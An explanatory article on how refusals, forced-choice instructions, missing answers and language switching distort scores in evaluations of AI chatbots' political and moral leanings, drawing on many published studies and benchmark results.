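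Researchers can also use a fixed prompt to compare models over time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports testing seven chatbots with the same wording as a 2024 analysis by David Rozado. On the Political Compass Test, xAI's Grok had moved noticeably to the right since Rozado's analysis. Even if a position that a model is forced to take means little by itself, a large change under the same prompt suggests that the model has changed.

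This defence is strongest when all the models comply with the same mild instruction. When they don't, the same wording doesn't put the same pressure on each model. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the threat of a lost job had no useful effect on GPT-4 and made Llama 2 less cooperative.

When a chatbot refused to answer, the Brookings researchers reminded it up to five times to pick an option. Most chatbots needed only one or two reminders. A chatbot that answered immediately and one that answered only after the fifth reminder would have received the same score for the same option, although the second answer is much weaker evidence of what users normally see.

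Forced choice is easier to justify when the model also has to choose in actual use. If a charity had a model approve or reject grant applications and never read its explanations, a test that demands a yes or no would resemble the model's actual work. Röttger and colleagues recommend matching the test to the likely use, checking the results with many different prompts, and limiting any claim about a model's values to the setting tested.

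### Chatbots that declined whole quizzes

Brookings tested seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. The other two, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search, were made by conservative social media companies. The researchers gave each chatbot the Political Compass Test and the Pew Research Center's 16-question Political Typology Quiz. They asked each question three times in new conversations and used the most common answer, or the median if all three differed.

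Google's Gemini consistently refused to answer, no matter how often the researchers repeated the instruction. It said that as an AI it had no political beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly picked an option and added context about the debate, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused far more often. When Sonnet 4.5 did answer, it sometimes said it had chosen arbitrarily because the researchers insisted.

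An arbitrary choice is worse for the evaluator than a missing one, because the quiz scores it as a normal answer. A model that picked at random throughout could look like a committed centrist, because its left-leaning and right-leaning answers would tend to cancel out. Trends across versions of a model can also be hard to interpret. Between the two versions of Claude, Anthropic might have changed the model's political leanings, its willingness to express them, or both, and the newer version gave too few answers to tell which.

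Brookings found that the mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, apart from Grok's shift on one of the quizzes. This finding doesn't cover Gemini, which didn't answer. If evaluators rank only the models that complete a quiz, they leave out the ones that held most firmly to neutrality, and readers may think chatbots as a group are more partisan than they are.

Refusals also depended on the question. Respondents to the Pew quiz rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. Nearly every chatbot either gave both parties 50 or did not respond, but Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. If a model declines to rate the parties but answers questions about taxes, its political score will be based on different subjects from Arya's.

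### How a word limit changed a political test

Evaluators can avoid invalid options by letting models write freely, but their instructions may still push a model towards one side. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reported in June on a Washington Post test that found varying degrees of left-leaning bias in chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The Post asked six models political questions and classified each reply as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

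According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's replies contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its replies.

The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level (age 14 or 15). One critic of the test reran it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first with the original instructions and then without some or all of them. In the last version, the critic also dropped any question on which fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

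| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun with the same instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without the instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Removing the instructions more than halved GPT-5.5's share of one-sided replies, even though none of them mentioned politics. The word limit probably worked like a mild forced choice, because a reply with room for only one argument can't present both sides. Another instruction was not to give "the essay" a title. Further tests suggested that the word "essay" might have made the models more likely to argue for one side, although the differences were within the margin of error.

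However, Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words nearly every time, so the limit didn't force one-sided answers. The same instruction affected some models much more than others, as the threats did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

The last row of the table reflects a change in the questions, not in the models' replies. One question the critic excluded was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Decoder reports that Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour. To count as balanced under the Post's classification, a model had to argue for a position that many Republicans reject.

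GPT-5.5 gave more one-sided replies than Claude in every version, but the difference shrank from roughly 40 points with the Post's instructions to about 25 without them, and to 16 once the fringe questions were removed.

Checking whether a reply presents both sides is also a lenient test of neutrality, since a reply can do that and still clearly prefer one. When the critic had AI judges look for such a preference in the last version, they found at least a slight lean to the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's replies and 29.5% of Claude's. The rerun therefore undermines the claim that GPT-5.5 usually ignores the right's arguments, but not the claim that it leans left.

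### Refusals that depend on the simulated respondent

In some value evaluations, a model answers as someone else. Sharma and colleagues used a 20-question survey that measures the stigma women feel after an abortion. They wrote 627 personas, each describing an imaginary respondent's age, race, education, religion and reproductive history. Six models then completed the survey three times for each persona.

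Only Llama-3.1-8B refused outright. It refused at least once for 107 of the 627 personas, or 17%, and the refusals were far more common for some kinds of persona than others:

| Persona | Refused at least once | Comparison group | Refused at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high-school education | 61.2% | Some college | 4.2% |
| Aged 15 to 18 | 60.0% | Aged 19 to 24 | 6.6% |
| "Other" race or ethnicity | 75.0% | White | 8.1% |
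| Very religious | 42.6% | Somewhat religious | 7.8% |

Some of these groups overlap. Teenagers rarely have a college education, and Llama-3.1-8B sometimes gave the persona being a minor as its reason for refusing. But age can't explain the whole education gap. Even if every teenager it refused had no more than a high-school education, it would still have refused at least 36% of the adults with that level of education. In other refusals, the model objected to the topic or to the survey's stigmatising answer options, which were the same for every persona.

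This pattern can make two models look different when they would give identical answers. Suppose a survey has 100 personas, 50 of them very religious. When they answer, both models give a self-judgement score of 3 to the very religious personas and 1 to the others. Model A answers for everyone and averages 2. Model B refuses for 20 of the very religious personas and averages 1.75 over the remaining 80. A reader would conclude that Model B portrays women as judging themselves less harshly, although the models agree on every persona they both answered for.

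In the actual study, repeating the survey left fewer personas without any answer. Llama-3.1-8B refused for 52 to 64 personas in each run, but for only 17 in all three. Sharma and colleagues dropped those 17 and averaged the valid answers they had for the rest. On the self-judgement scale, which runs from 0 to 4, the missing 17 could change the overall average by at most about 0.11 points, compared with up to 0.41 points if the survey had been run only once. The effect could be greater for small groups, such as the 15-to-18 group, which had only 35 personas.

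### Refusals that depend on the experimental condition

Models may also answer in one part of an experiment but not in another. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political psychology experiments with ten models in place of people. The original experiments tested motivated reasoning, processing information in a way that favours a desired conclusion. Participants read different information about a policy, such as drilling for oil, then rated their support for it.

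Pate and colleagues left a model out of an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition. Only three of the ten models gave enough answers to be included in all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was excluded from all of them.

How often models failed to answer varied with the experimental condition. In the experiment on an energy law, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only in conditions that told participants they would have to justify their party affiliation. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 instead failed to answer most often when the prompt gave no such motivation. In the drilling experiment, which also covered an immigration bill, six models skipped many questions in the control conditions, where participants read no arguments about the policy. One possible reason is that without arguments to weigh, a model can only offer an opinion of its own.

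Missing control answers are especially damaging because the drilling experiment measured how far each set of arguments moved support from the control baseline. Without that baseline, an evaluator can't calculate the change, even if the model answered every question in the other 24 conditions. Failing to answer in the two control conditions was therefore enough to remove a model from the comparison.

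Keeping the incomplete data would also have made comparisons with the baseline unreliable. Suppose a model would oppose drilling in half of its control replies and support it in the rest, but refuses to give most of the opposing replies. Its baseline would overstate its support for drilling. If it then answered every question after reading arguments for drilling, and half its replies still opposed it, the evaluator would conclude that the arguments had reduced its support when they had no effect.

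Some of the missing answers in this study may not have been refusals. Four of the five reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, dropped out of at least two experiments. In early trials, such models often failed to respond when limited to 1,000 tokens, so Pate and colleagues raised the limit to 2,000. Some replies may still have run out of space before reaching an answer. If some prompts led to longer reasoning than others, the number of missing answers would also vary by condition, but for reasons unrelated to the model's willingness to express a political opinion.

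## Ways of scoring silence on a value scale

Suppose a political test has 98 questions, and each answer scores between −1 (far left) and +1 (far right). A model answers 75 questions, averages +0.2 on them and refuses the other 23. Its answers add up to 15 points. If r is the share of questions refused, m is the average on the answered questions and v is the value the evaluator gives each refusal, the overall score is

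(1 − r)m + rv

| Treatment of the 23 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 15 / 75 | +0.20 |
| Score each at the midpoint, 0 | 15 / 98 | +0.15 |
| Use other models' commonest answers, here averaging −0.5 | (15 − 11.5) / 98 | +0.04 |
| Score each as far left, −1 | (15 − 23) / 98 | −0.08 |
| Score each as far right, +1 | (15 + 23) / 98 | +0.39 |

Small differences between these scores can change a ranking. A second model that answered everything and averaged +0.18 would be to the left of this one if the evaluator dropped refusals, but to the right if the evaluator scored them at the midpoint.

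The model's overall score shifts from right to left only when each refusal is scored as −1. To lean left over the whole test, the model would have needed to average below −0.65 on the 23 questions it refused, far below its average of +0.2 on the others. An evaluator who assigns −1 makes an even stronger assumption, that every missing answer would have been as far left as the scale allows.

Giving refusals an extreme score makes more sense on a scale that runs from bad to good. If a test measures whether a model will condemn torture, an evaluator could reasonably count a refusal as a failure, but a model that declines to discuss torture would then get the same score as one that defends it. On a left–right scale, neither end is a failure, so the evaluator has no good reason to pick one end over the other.

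### Dropping the refusal

The simplest rule is to score only the answers a model gives. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) removed refusals before applying seven instruments for measuring bias, including word lists and a trained toxicity classifier. These instruments score the text of a reply, so they have nothing to measure when a model declines. A model that refused half the questions about immigration and answered the rest even-handedly could get the same bias score as a model that answered them all even-handedly.

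Dropping refusals matters most when a model refuses one side more than the other. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), researchers asked 11 models to argue for, argue against or write neutrally about 14 topics. They confirmed 790 refusals by hand, about 1% of all replies, and three models accounted for 84% of them. Every model with more than one refusal refused to argue against topics more often than for them. Across all the models, refusals to argue against were 2.86 times as common as refusals to argue for.

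Dropping the refusals would hardly change the averages for most of these models. For the three that refused most, it would remove mostly one kind of text, along with the evidence that they treated the two sides differently.

### Dropping the question for every model

An evaluator can also remove any question that one of the models failed to answer. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) did this when it compared ten models with 50,116 people who had taken the European Social Survey. The researchers asked each model 53 survey questions, 20 times each, and used its most common answer to each question. For every person and question, they divided the distance between the model's answer and the person's by the number of options, then subtracted the result from 1. A model's alignment score is the average of these values, and a score of 1 would mean it always gave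 the same answer as the respondents.

Five of the ten models answered all 53 questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 46. To compare the models directly, Wightman and colleagues excluded eight questions that at least one model did not answer. Most of the eight concerned controversial topics or specific institutions. Four were also among the questions that human respondents most often left unanswered.

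The study gives scores on both sets of questions, which shows how much the exclusion mattered:

| Model | Questions answered | Alignment, full set | Alignment, without the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 0.746 | 0.745 |
| Mistral Large | 53 | 0.717 | 0.708 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53 | 0.634 | 0.611 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 0.609 | 0.591 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 0.607 | 0.581 |

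The top six of the ten models kept their order. GPT-5.2 moved from ninth to seventh, but the models around it were within about 0.01 of each other on both sets.

The gaps between models changed more than the ranking did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over DeepSeek V3 grew from 0.061 to 0.088, because DeepSeek V3 lost eight questions on which it had scored well. Its two averages imply a score of about 0.76 on those questions, compared with 0.61 on the others. The other four models that answered everything also scored higher on the eight, with implied scores of about 0.77 or 0.78. The models' answers to these controversial questions may have been unusually close to European opinion, or the questions may have had fewer options, which tends to raise scores under this formula.

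The rule also left many refusals in place, and Claude Opus 4.7 still declined to answer 11.8% of the time on the remaining questions. Those refusals had no effect on its score, because the researchers used its most common answer over the 20 attempts. The alignment score therefore doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.7, the model closest to European opinion, also declined most often.

### Scoring a refusal at the midpoint

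Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, used the midpoint as a last resort. Their survey, MoralChoice, gave 28 models moral scenarios with two possible actions each. In 680 of the scenarios, including one about whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life, neither action was clearly better.

The researchers worded each scenario in six ways and collected ten replies to each wording of the ambiguous scenarios. They discarded invalid replies and calculated how often the model chose each action in the rest. If a wording produced no valid reply, they gave each action a probability of 0.5. They then averaged over the six wordings.

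A single reply can therefore change the score for a wording a lot, even when the model's behavior is almost identical. If a model declines nine times out of ten and picks the first action once, that wording scores 1.0 for the first action. If it declines all ten times, the wording scores 0.5.

In this survey, a model that chose each action half the time would also score 0.5, and Scherrer and colleagues interpret an even split as uncertainty. A model that consistently declined to choose would therefore appear uncertain about which action to take.

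They tried to prevent refusals by telling models not to begin with phrases such as "I cannot". Some models still refused the ambiguous scenarios fairly often, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Yet both were among the models with clear preferences, which averaged roughly an 80–20 split between the two actions. The midpoint rule pulls scores towards 50–50, so it can't have created those preferences and, if anything, made them look weaker.

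The rule can have a much larger effect when refusals are common. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations between six AI systems and scripted users who differed only in their political identity. Each user revealed that identity through small talk, asked a question about a topic such as abortion or climate change, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted a reply that took no position as a refusal, even if the system discussed the topic at length.

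On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered other users. Scoring its refusals at the midpoint of the scale would give most of its conversations the same score. This would make Claude seem to treat users much more alike than it did, even though whether it answered depended on their politics.

Dropping the refusals would instead leave very few conversations with anyone but strong conservatives, which would weaken any comparison between users.

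The midpoint rule would also hide a difference between Grok and Gemma, a Google model. On contested political topics, Grok gave liberal users centrist answers, while Gemma almost always refused to take a position. Both would score near the middle for liberal users, although only Grok had stated a view.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that a middle option such as "maybe" is ambiguous even when people choose it, and doesn't reliably indicate neutrality. The paper argues that offering a middle option is different from letting the respondent decline. A moderate opinion on abortion is still an opinion, so an evaluator who scores refusals as moderate can't distinguish a model with moderate views from one that refuses to answer. Under that scoring, a model that refused every question on the 98-question test would score exactly 0.

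### Filling in the commonest answer

Another approach replaces a missing answer with the most frequent one. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested both this method and dropping refusals in *GYROval*. They gave 20 models 225 short scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action reflecting opposing values, such as obedience and personal autonomy. A model's score was the share of its replies that favoured one of the two values.

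The researchers tested whether the models kept the same order when the topic, language or other conditions changed. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and close to 0 when many rankings are unrelated. In the main analysis they excluded unusable replies. They then tried other choices, such as replacing those replies with the most common answer or keeping a scenario that appeared twice by mistake, for a total of 48 variants.

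The results hardly moved. Replacing the unusable replies changed W by no more than 0.0051, and the main conclusions held in every variant.

This is weak evidence that the treatment of refusals doesn't matter in general, because only 2,658 of the 148,500 replies in English (1.8%) were unusable. Of those, only 51 were explicit refusals, and the rest were blank or unreadable.

The replacement also seems to have skipped the most difficult cases. It changed 1,518 unusable replies and left 1,140. This is exactly the number of replies in the 38 cases where a model gave no usable reply to a scenario in any of its 30 attempts (38 × 30 = 1,140). Didenko and colleagues therefore probably replaced each unusable reply with the same model's most common answer to the same scenario, which was impossible when the model had never given a usable answer.

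The typical model gave the same answer in about 99.5% of its attempts, so filling in a few lost repeats could hardly have changed its score. Three models never answered 11 of the 225 scenarios. The missing answers could have moved a model's overall score by up to about five percentage points, but this check doesn't show whether they would have.

An evaluator could fill in refused questions with other models' answers, as in the third row of the opening table. This makes a model that refuses often look more conventional than it may be. In that example, the other models leaned left on the refused questions, so using their answers removed most of the model's rightward lean without any evidence that it agreed with them.

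### Estimating refusal and leaning separately

Wachter and colleagues estimate refusal separately from political leaning, so refusals have no position on the political scale. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a trait of each respondent together with the properties of each question. The first stage of their statistical model estimates how likely an AI model is to decline, and the second estimates the leaning of the answers it gives.

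They prepared 105 statements on American social and economic issues and asked each model how far it agreed, without listing any options. Another language model sorted the replies into "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" and "prefer not to answer". For each statement, the first stage is

P(decline) = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline, β is the value of θ at which a model is equally likely to decline the statement or answer it, and α is how sharply the probability of declining rises around that value. For a statement with α = 1.5 and β = 1, a model with θ = 2 would decline 82% of the time and a model with θ = 0 would decline 18% of the time.

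The second stage uses only the answers given. With the options in order from left-leaning to right-leaning, it compares each option j with the next one:

P(option j + 1, given j or j + 1) = exp(α(θ − βⱼ)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − βⱼ)))

The values of θ and α are new estimates, and θ now stands for the model's political leaning. Each βⱼ is the leaning at which the model is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring options. These thresholds can differ between statements, so moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" may indicate a bigger shift in leaning on one statement than on another.

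Both formulas appear here in their standard form. The published paper has a minus sign in each denominator, which would allow probabilities below 0 or above 1. It also gives the second formula's condition as "option j or higher", which belongs to a slightly different model.

To calibrate the scale, Wachter and colleagues needed models with known leanings. They retrained GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model with about one billion parameters to produce a liberal and a conservative version of each. The retraining removed most of the reticence:

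| Model | Original declined | Liberal version declined | Conservative version declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

When the original Llama did answer, its leaning fell between those of its two retrained versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models, particularly ChatGPT, are much less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed.

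The refusal rates support the narrower conclusion that GPT-3.5 rarely took a side when it didn't have to. In a typical run it answered only about eight of the 105 statements, so the estimate of its leaning is based on a small and probably unrepresentative selection. The second stage drops refusals, as the simplest rule does, and has the same risk of bias.

The calibration also has limits. The scale measures leanings relative to the retrained models, so if those models express exaggerated views, almost any ordinary model will fall in the middle. The researchers knew what outputs to expect when they checked the retrained models' leanings by hand. They acknowledge that the choice of these models strongly affects the results and that the way replies are sorted needs further validation.

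The 630 replies to each statement also came from only six models, with 105 replies each. Repeated replies from one model are not independent, so they give little evidence about how the statements would work with other models. An evaluator who applied the published α and β values to a 2026 model would be assuming that it responds to the statements much as three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of a very small Llama did.

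Timoneda reports how often a system takes a position and, separately, what position it takes. This approach needs no calibration models and would reveal Claude's unequal treatment of users on abortion. The positions a system does take can still be unrepresentative, so the study also calculates bounds for the missing ones.

### Whether declining expresses a value

Scoring a refusal at the midpoint of the scale treats it as a moderate opinion, while dropping it treats it as no evidence of an opinion. Researchers disagree about whether declining to answer is itself a value, the absence of one, or a policy set by the company.

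The argument for counting silence as a value depends on refusals being selective. A newspaper that criticised one party and never commented on the other would reveal a preference through what it left out. The models in *Clash of Languages* that repeatedly refused to argue against a topic may similarly have favoured one side. But a general rule against insults could produce the same pattern, if essays against a topic are more likely to insult a group of people.

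The argument for treating a refusal as an absence is that the model may have no settled opinion to withhold. In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, small changes in wording reversed many forced answers, and nearly all the replies without a valid choice included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion. In the MoralChoice results, however, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 refused fairly often but had clear preferences when they answered, so a model that often refuses can still have a consistent leaning, at least on moral dilemmas.

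The third view, that declining is a company policy, has the most direct support. When Timoneda asked about pineapple on pizza, every system adapted its answer to the user's taste, but the same systems often withheld a position on abortion. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy rather than an inability.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu found substantially higher refusal rates in models developed in China than in models from elsewhere. They focus on government censorship as a source of bias. Companies also openly state policies on how their models should handle political opinions. OpenAI, for example, counts a model's expression of a personal political opinion as a form of bias.

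None of this proves that a model has a hidden opinion. A model that takes a side on pizza may still have no settled preference on abortion. Retraining doesn't prove it either, because the liberal version of GPT-3.5 may have learned its opinions from the new training material. As Timoneda notes, companies disclose only part of how they shape their models' political answers, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a refusal comes from training, hidden instructions or a filter.

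A policy can still favour one side, whatever the company intended. Evaluators can test for this without guessing at the missing opinions or deciding whether a refusal is worth 0 or −1. They can ask a model to argue each side of the same issue, or have users with different politics ask it the same question, and compare the refusal rates. For the model in the opening example, an evaluator could report an average of +0.2 on the 75 questions it answered and list the subjects of the 23 it declined. If the model also refused to write 12% of the essays for one side and 4% for the other, the difference would be evidence of unequal treatment.

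## When the language of the question changes who answers

Evaluators often put the same questions to a model in two languages and compare the scores. The scores can differ for three reasons: the model may refuse more often in one language, it may switch languages so that the scoring program can't read some of its replies, or it may express different views.

Refusals, discarded replies and changed answers can all shift a model's average score on a value scale by the same amount. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about a government, and the evaluator scores each favourable reply as +1 and each critical one as −1. In English, half the replies are favourable and half are critical, so the average is 0. In Chinese, the model declines 20 questions that it would have answered critically. That leaves 50 favourable replies and 30 critical ones, for an average of +0.25. The average would also be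 +0.25 if the model wrote those 20 critical replies in English and a program that expected Chinese discarded them. It would be about the same if the model answered everything in Chinese but gave favourable replies to 12 or 13 of the questions it had answered critically in English.

### Refusal rates in different languages

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, most of them in both Chinese and English. The models generally refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between models from China and models from elsewhere. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions and DeepSeek about 36%, while GPT-4o refused none.

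The language in which a model refuses most often varies by model. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, and Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some of the replies counted as refusals only stated that the model didn't know the politician, so part of the pattern may reflect gaps in knowledge.

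A filter can also treat languages differently. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked five models whether it is ethical to genetically modify humans. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Phi-4 answered the question in English, but content filters blocked it in Norwegian. The researchers ran these three models on Microsoft's Azure service and the other two elsewhere, so a shared filter may have caused all three refusals.

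Counting only explicit refusals can misrepresent the difference between languages. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave Chinese-developed models political requests, such as help with organising a petition, in English and Chinese. In Chinese, 23% of replies deflected the request, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Setting a request in China instead of a foreign country raised the explicit refusal rate by about 62 percentage points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Counting deflections as well made the increase in Chinese larger, though it was still smaller than in English.

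Politeness may have a similar effect. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* on tests that several governments' AI safety institutes ran on two models in ten languages. They found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejection, which they attribute to cultural norms. A program that searches for translations of "I can't help with that" could miss many of these refusals.

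A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is willing to help. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small models 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 in English. In Somali, it refused only seven but complied with just 12. The other 81 replies were incoherent, off topic, in the wrong language or otherwise impossible to classify. On 50 harmless Somali requests, only 6% of its replies were on topic. Llama's safeguards may well be weaker in Somali, but its poor command of the language makes this hard to measure.

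### Refusals in the state media audit

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether government control of the press affects language models through their training data. In one test, they asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English about China's leaders and institutions. The replies to the Chinese prompts were generally more favourable.

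*Model Audit*, part of the study's companion website, repeats the test on nine newer models. It uses 828 prompts about leaders, countries and institutions in six nations. Google Translate puts both replies into the same language, and a panel of AI judges picks the one that reflects more positively on the subject. The score is the average share of judges that pick the reply to the Chinese prompt, so 0.5 means no difference between the languages.

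Under the original method, the judges treated refusals like any other reply, and refusals typically lost. A refusal contains nothing positive about its subject, so even a lukewarm description is likely to beat it. Suppose a model is equally favourable in both languages but refuses 20% of the prompts in English only. If every refusal loses, the Chinese replies win all of those comparisons and half of the others, for a score of 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. If the model refuses them only in Chinese, the score is 0.4, and either score would look like a difference in opinion.

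The risk was serious for two of the newer models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts in at least one language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. The audit therefore dropped every prompt that a model had refused in either language. Without those prompts, all nine models still gave more favourable replies in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions.

Another of the original experiments provides evidence of a real difference in content. Waight and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media. After only 6,400 documents, its replies to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Such material can therefore change what a model writes about the government, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from it.

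Dropping the refused prompts removes one bias but leaves other uncertainties. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.59 on China. If its refusals were spread evenly over the six countries, then had it answered every prompt, its score could have been anywhere from 0.46 to 0.68, a range that includes no difference. The true range is probably narrower, because models often refused prompts about leaders outside China on the grounds of non-interference. The audit also detects refusals by searching for common phrases, so it could miss deflections like those Liu and colleagues found in Chinese.

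A model can score near 0.5 without being neutral. According to the audit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap is small because its English replies about China were already strongly favourable.

### Shifts that refusals can't explain

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, labelled refusals separately from opinions, so readers can check whether refusals could explain a shift. They asked four models to write letters, reports and other texts about 60 political issues, with 18,000 prompts in each language. Another model sorted each text into one of five positions, from "only pro" to "only con", or marked it as a refusal.

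On issues concerning China, 10.9% of DeepSeek-V3's texts were "only pro" in English and 30.2% in Chinese. The model refused 0.5% of the English prompts and 3.7% of the Chinese ones, too few to have produced this shift. Even if all the refused English prompts would have led to "only pro" texts and none of the refused Chinese prompts would have, the shift would still be almost 19 percentage points.

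Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, came even closer to removing refusals from the comparison. They gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. Of 3,720 planned answers, 3,711 (99.8%) were usable. Technical limits on Mistral Large caused eight of the other nine to be missing, and the last was a reply the program couldn't read.

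The researchers also matched the questions. A question counted towards a comparison between two languages only if the same model had given a valid answer in both. Language switching wasn't a problem, because the model had to answer with a single digit. These are the economic scores, where lower numbers are further left:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
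| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

In English, the three OpenAI models score almost the same on economics, so an evaluator might conclude that OpenAI's models had not shifted from one generation to the next. But in French, GPT-5.2 is more than six points to the left of GPT-3.5. Mistral Large is the furthest right of the five models in English and the furthest left in Spanish.

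On the economic and social scales, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and each of the other languages. Some of these reversals mean little because the models' scores were so close.

Translation could have caused some of the shifts, so the researchers repeated the test with new machine translations. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few particular questions, 12 held up. The exception was Mistral Large's move to the left in Spanish, which shrank from 1.72 points to 1.19 and became sensitive to the choice of questions.

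The models answered at a high rate because they were forced to choose, and forced answers can change with slight rewording even within one language. The study therefore shows that the scores depend on language, but not that each model has a settled French or Spanish ideology. The effect also isn't universal. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a test of six models on 239 policy statements in five western European languages that found very few significant differences between languages.

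### Unanswered exam questions

Language also affects knowledge scores. Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues (2025), in *Kaleidoscope*, collected 20,911 multiple-choice questions from real exams in 18 languages, about half of which require the model to interpret an image. They counted invalid replies as wrong in the main score and also reported accuracy on the valid replies alone:

| Model | Invalid replies | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, valid replies |
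|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8% | 62.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.04% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Pangea-7B | 7.4% | 31.3% | 34.0% |

Dropping the invalid replies cuts Claude's lead over GPT-4o from 4.6 points to 1.8 and moves Pangea ahead of Molmo.

Unanswered questions were concentrated in languages with less digital text to train on, especially those that don't use the Latin alphabet, but language alone can't explain the failures. Pangea gave no valid answer to 452 of the 1,000 Telugu questions, all of which included an image. Almost all of its invalid replies were to image questions. On text-only questions, which covered 16 of the 18 languages, only 0.03% of its replies were invalid.

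Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also left many English questions unanswered, mainly on health and medicine. Salazar and colleagues attribute this to company policy. A missing answer may therefore reflect a safety rule in English but trouble with the image, the language or the required format in Telugu, and the valid-reply score excludes missing answers of either kind.

The medical benchmark *HealMed* separates explicit refusals from language problems. GPT-4o refused few questions, almost all of them in Swahili (1.5% of the open-ended questions) or Zulu (2.0%). The three newer models refused no questions in either language.

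Language switching was much more common than refusals. Across ten models, replies in the wrong language or a mixture of languages affected 17.0% of the Swahili results and 30.9% of the Zulu results. Average quality scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were 0.94 points lower in Swahili than in English and 1.26 points lower in Zulu. *HealMed* gives refusal rates for only two of those ten models, but both were close to zero. An evaluator who checked only for refusals in these two languages would miss the far larger problem of language switching.

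### Measuring language switching

The Language Confusion Benchmark tests whether models reply in the language the user wants. Its main measure is the line-level pass rate, the share of replies in which a program identifies every line as being in the right language. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) also describes a word-level pass rate, which detects stray English words in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Both measures are strict, since one English line is enough to fail a long reply in Arabic.

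In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), the model Command R passed the line-level test about 99% of the time when the question and the expected reply were in the same language, but only about 74% of the time when the prompt asked for a reply in a different language. An evaluator who writes the instructions in English and the questions in Hindi could therefore cause some of the language switching.

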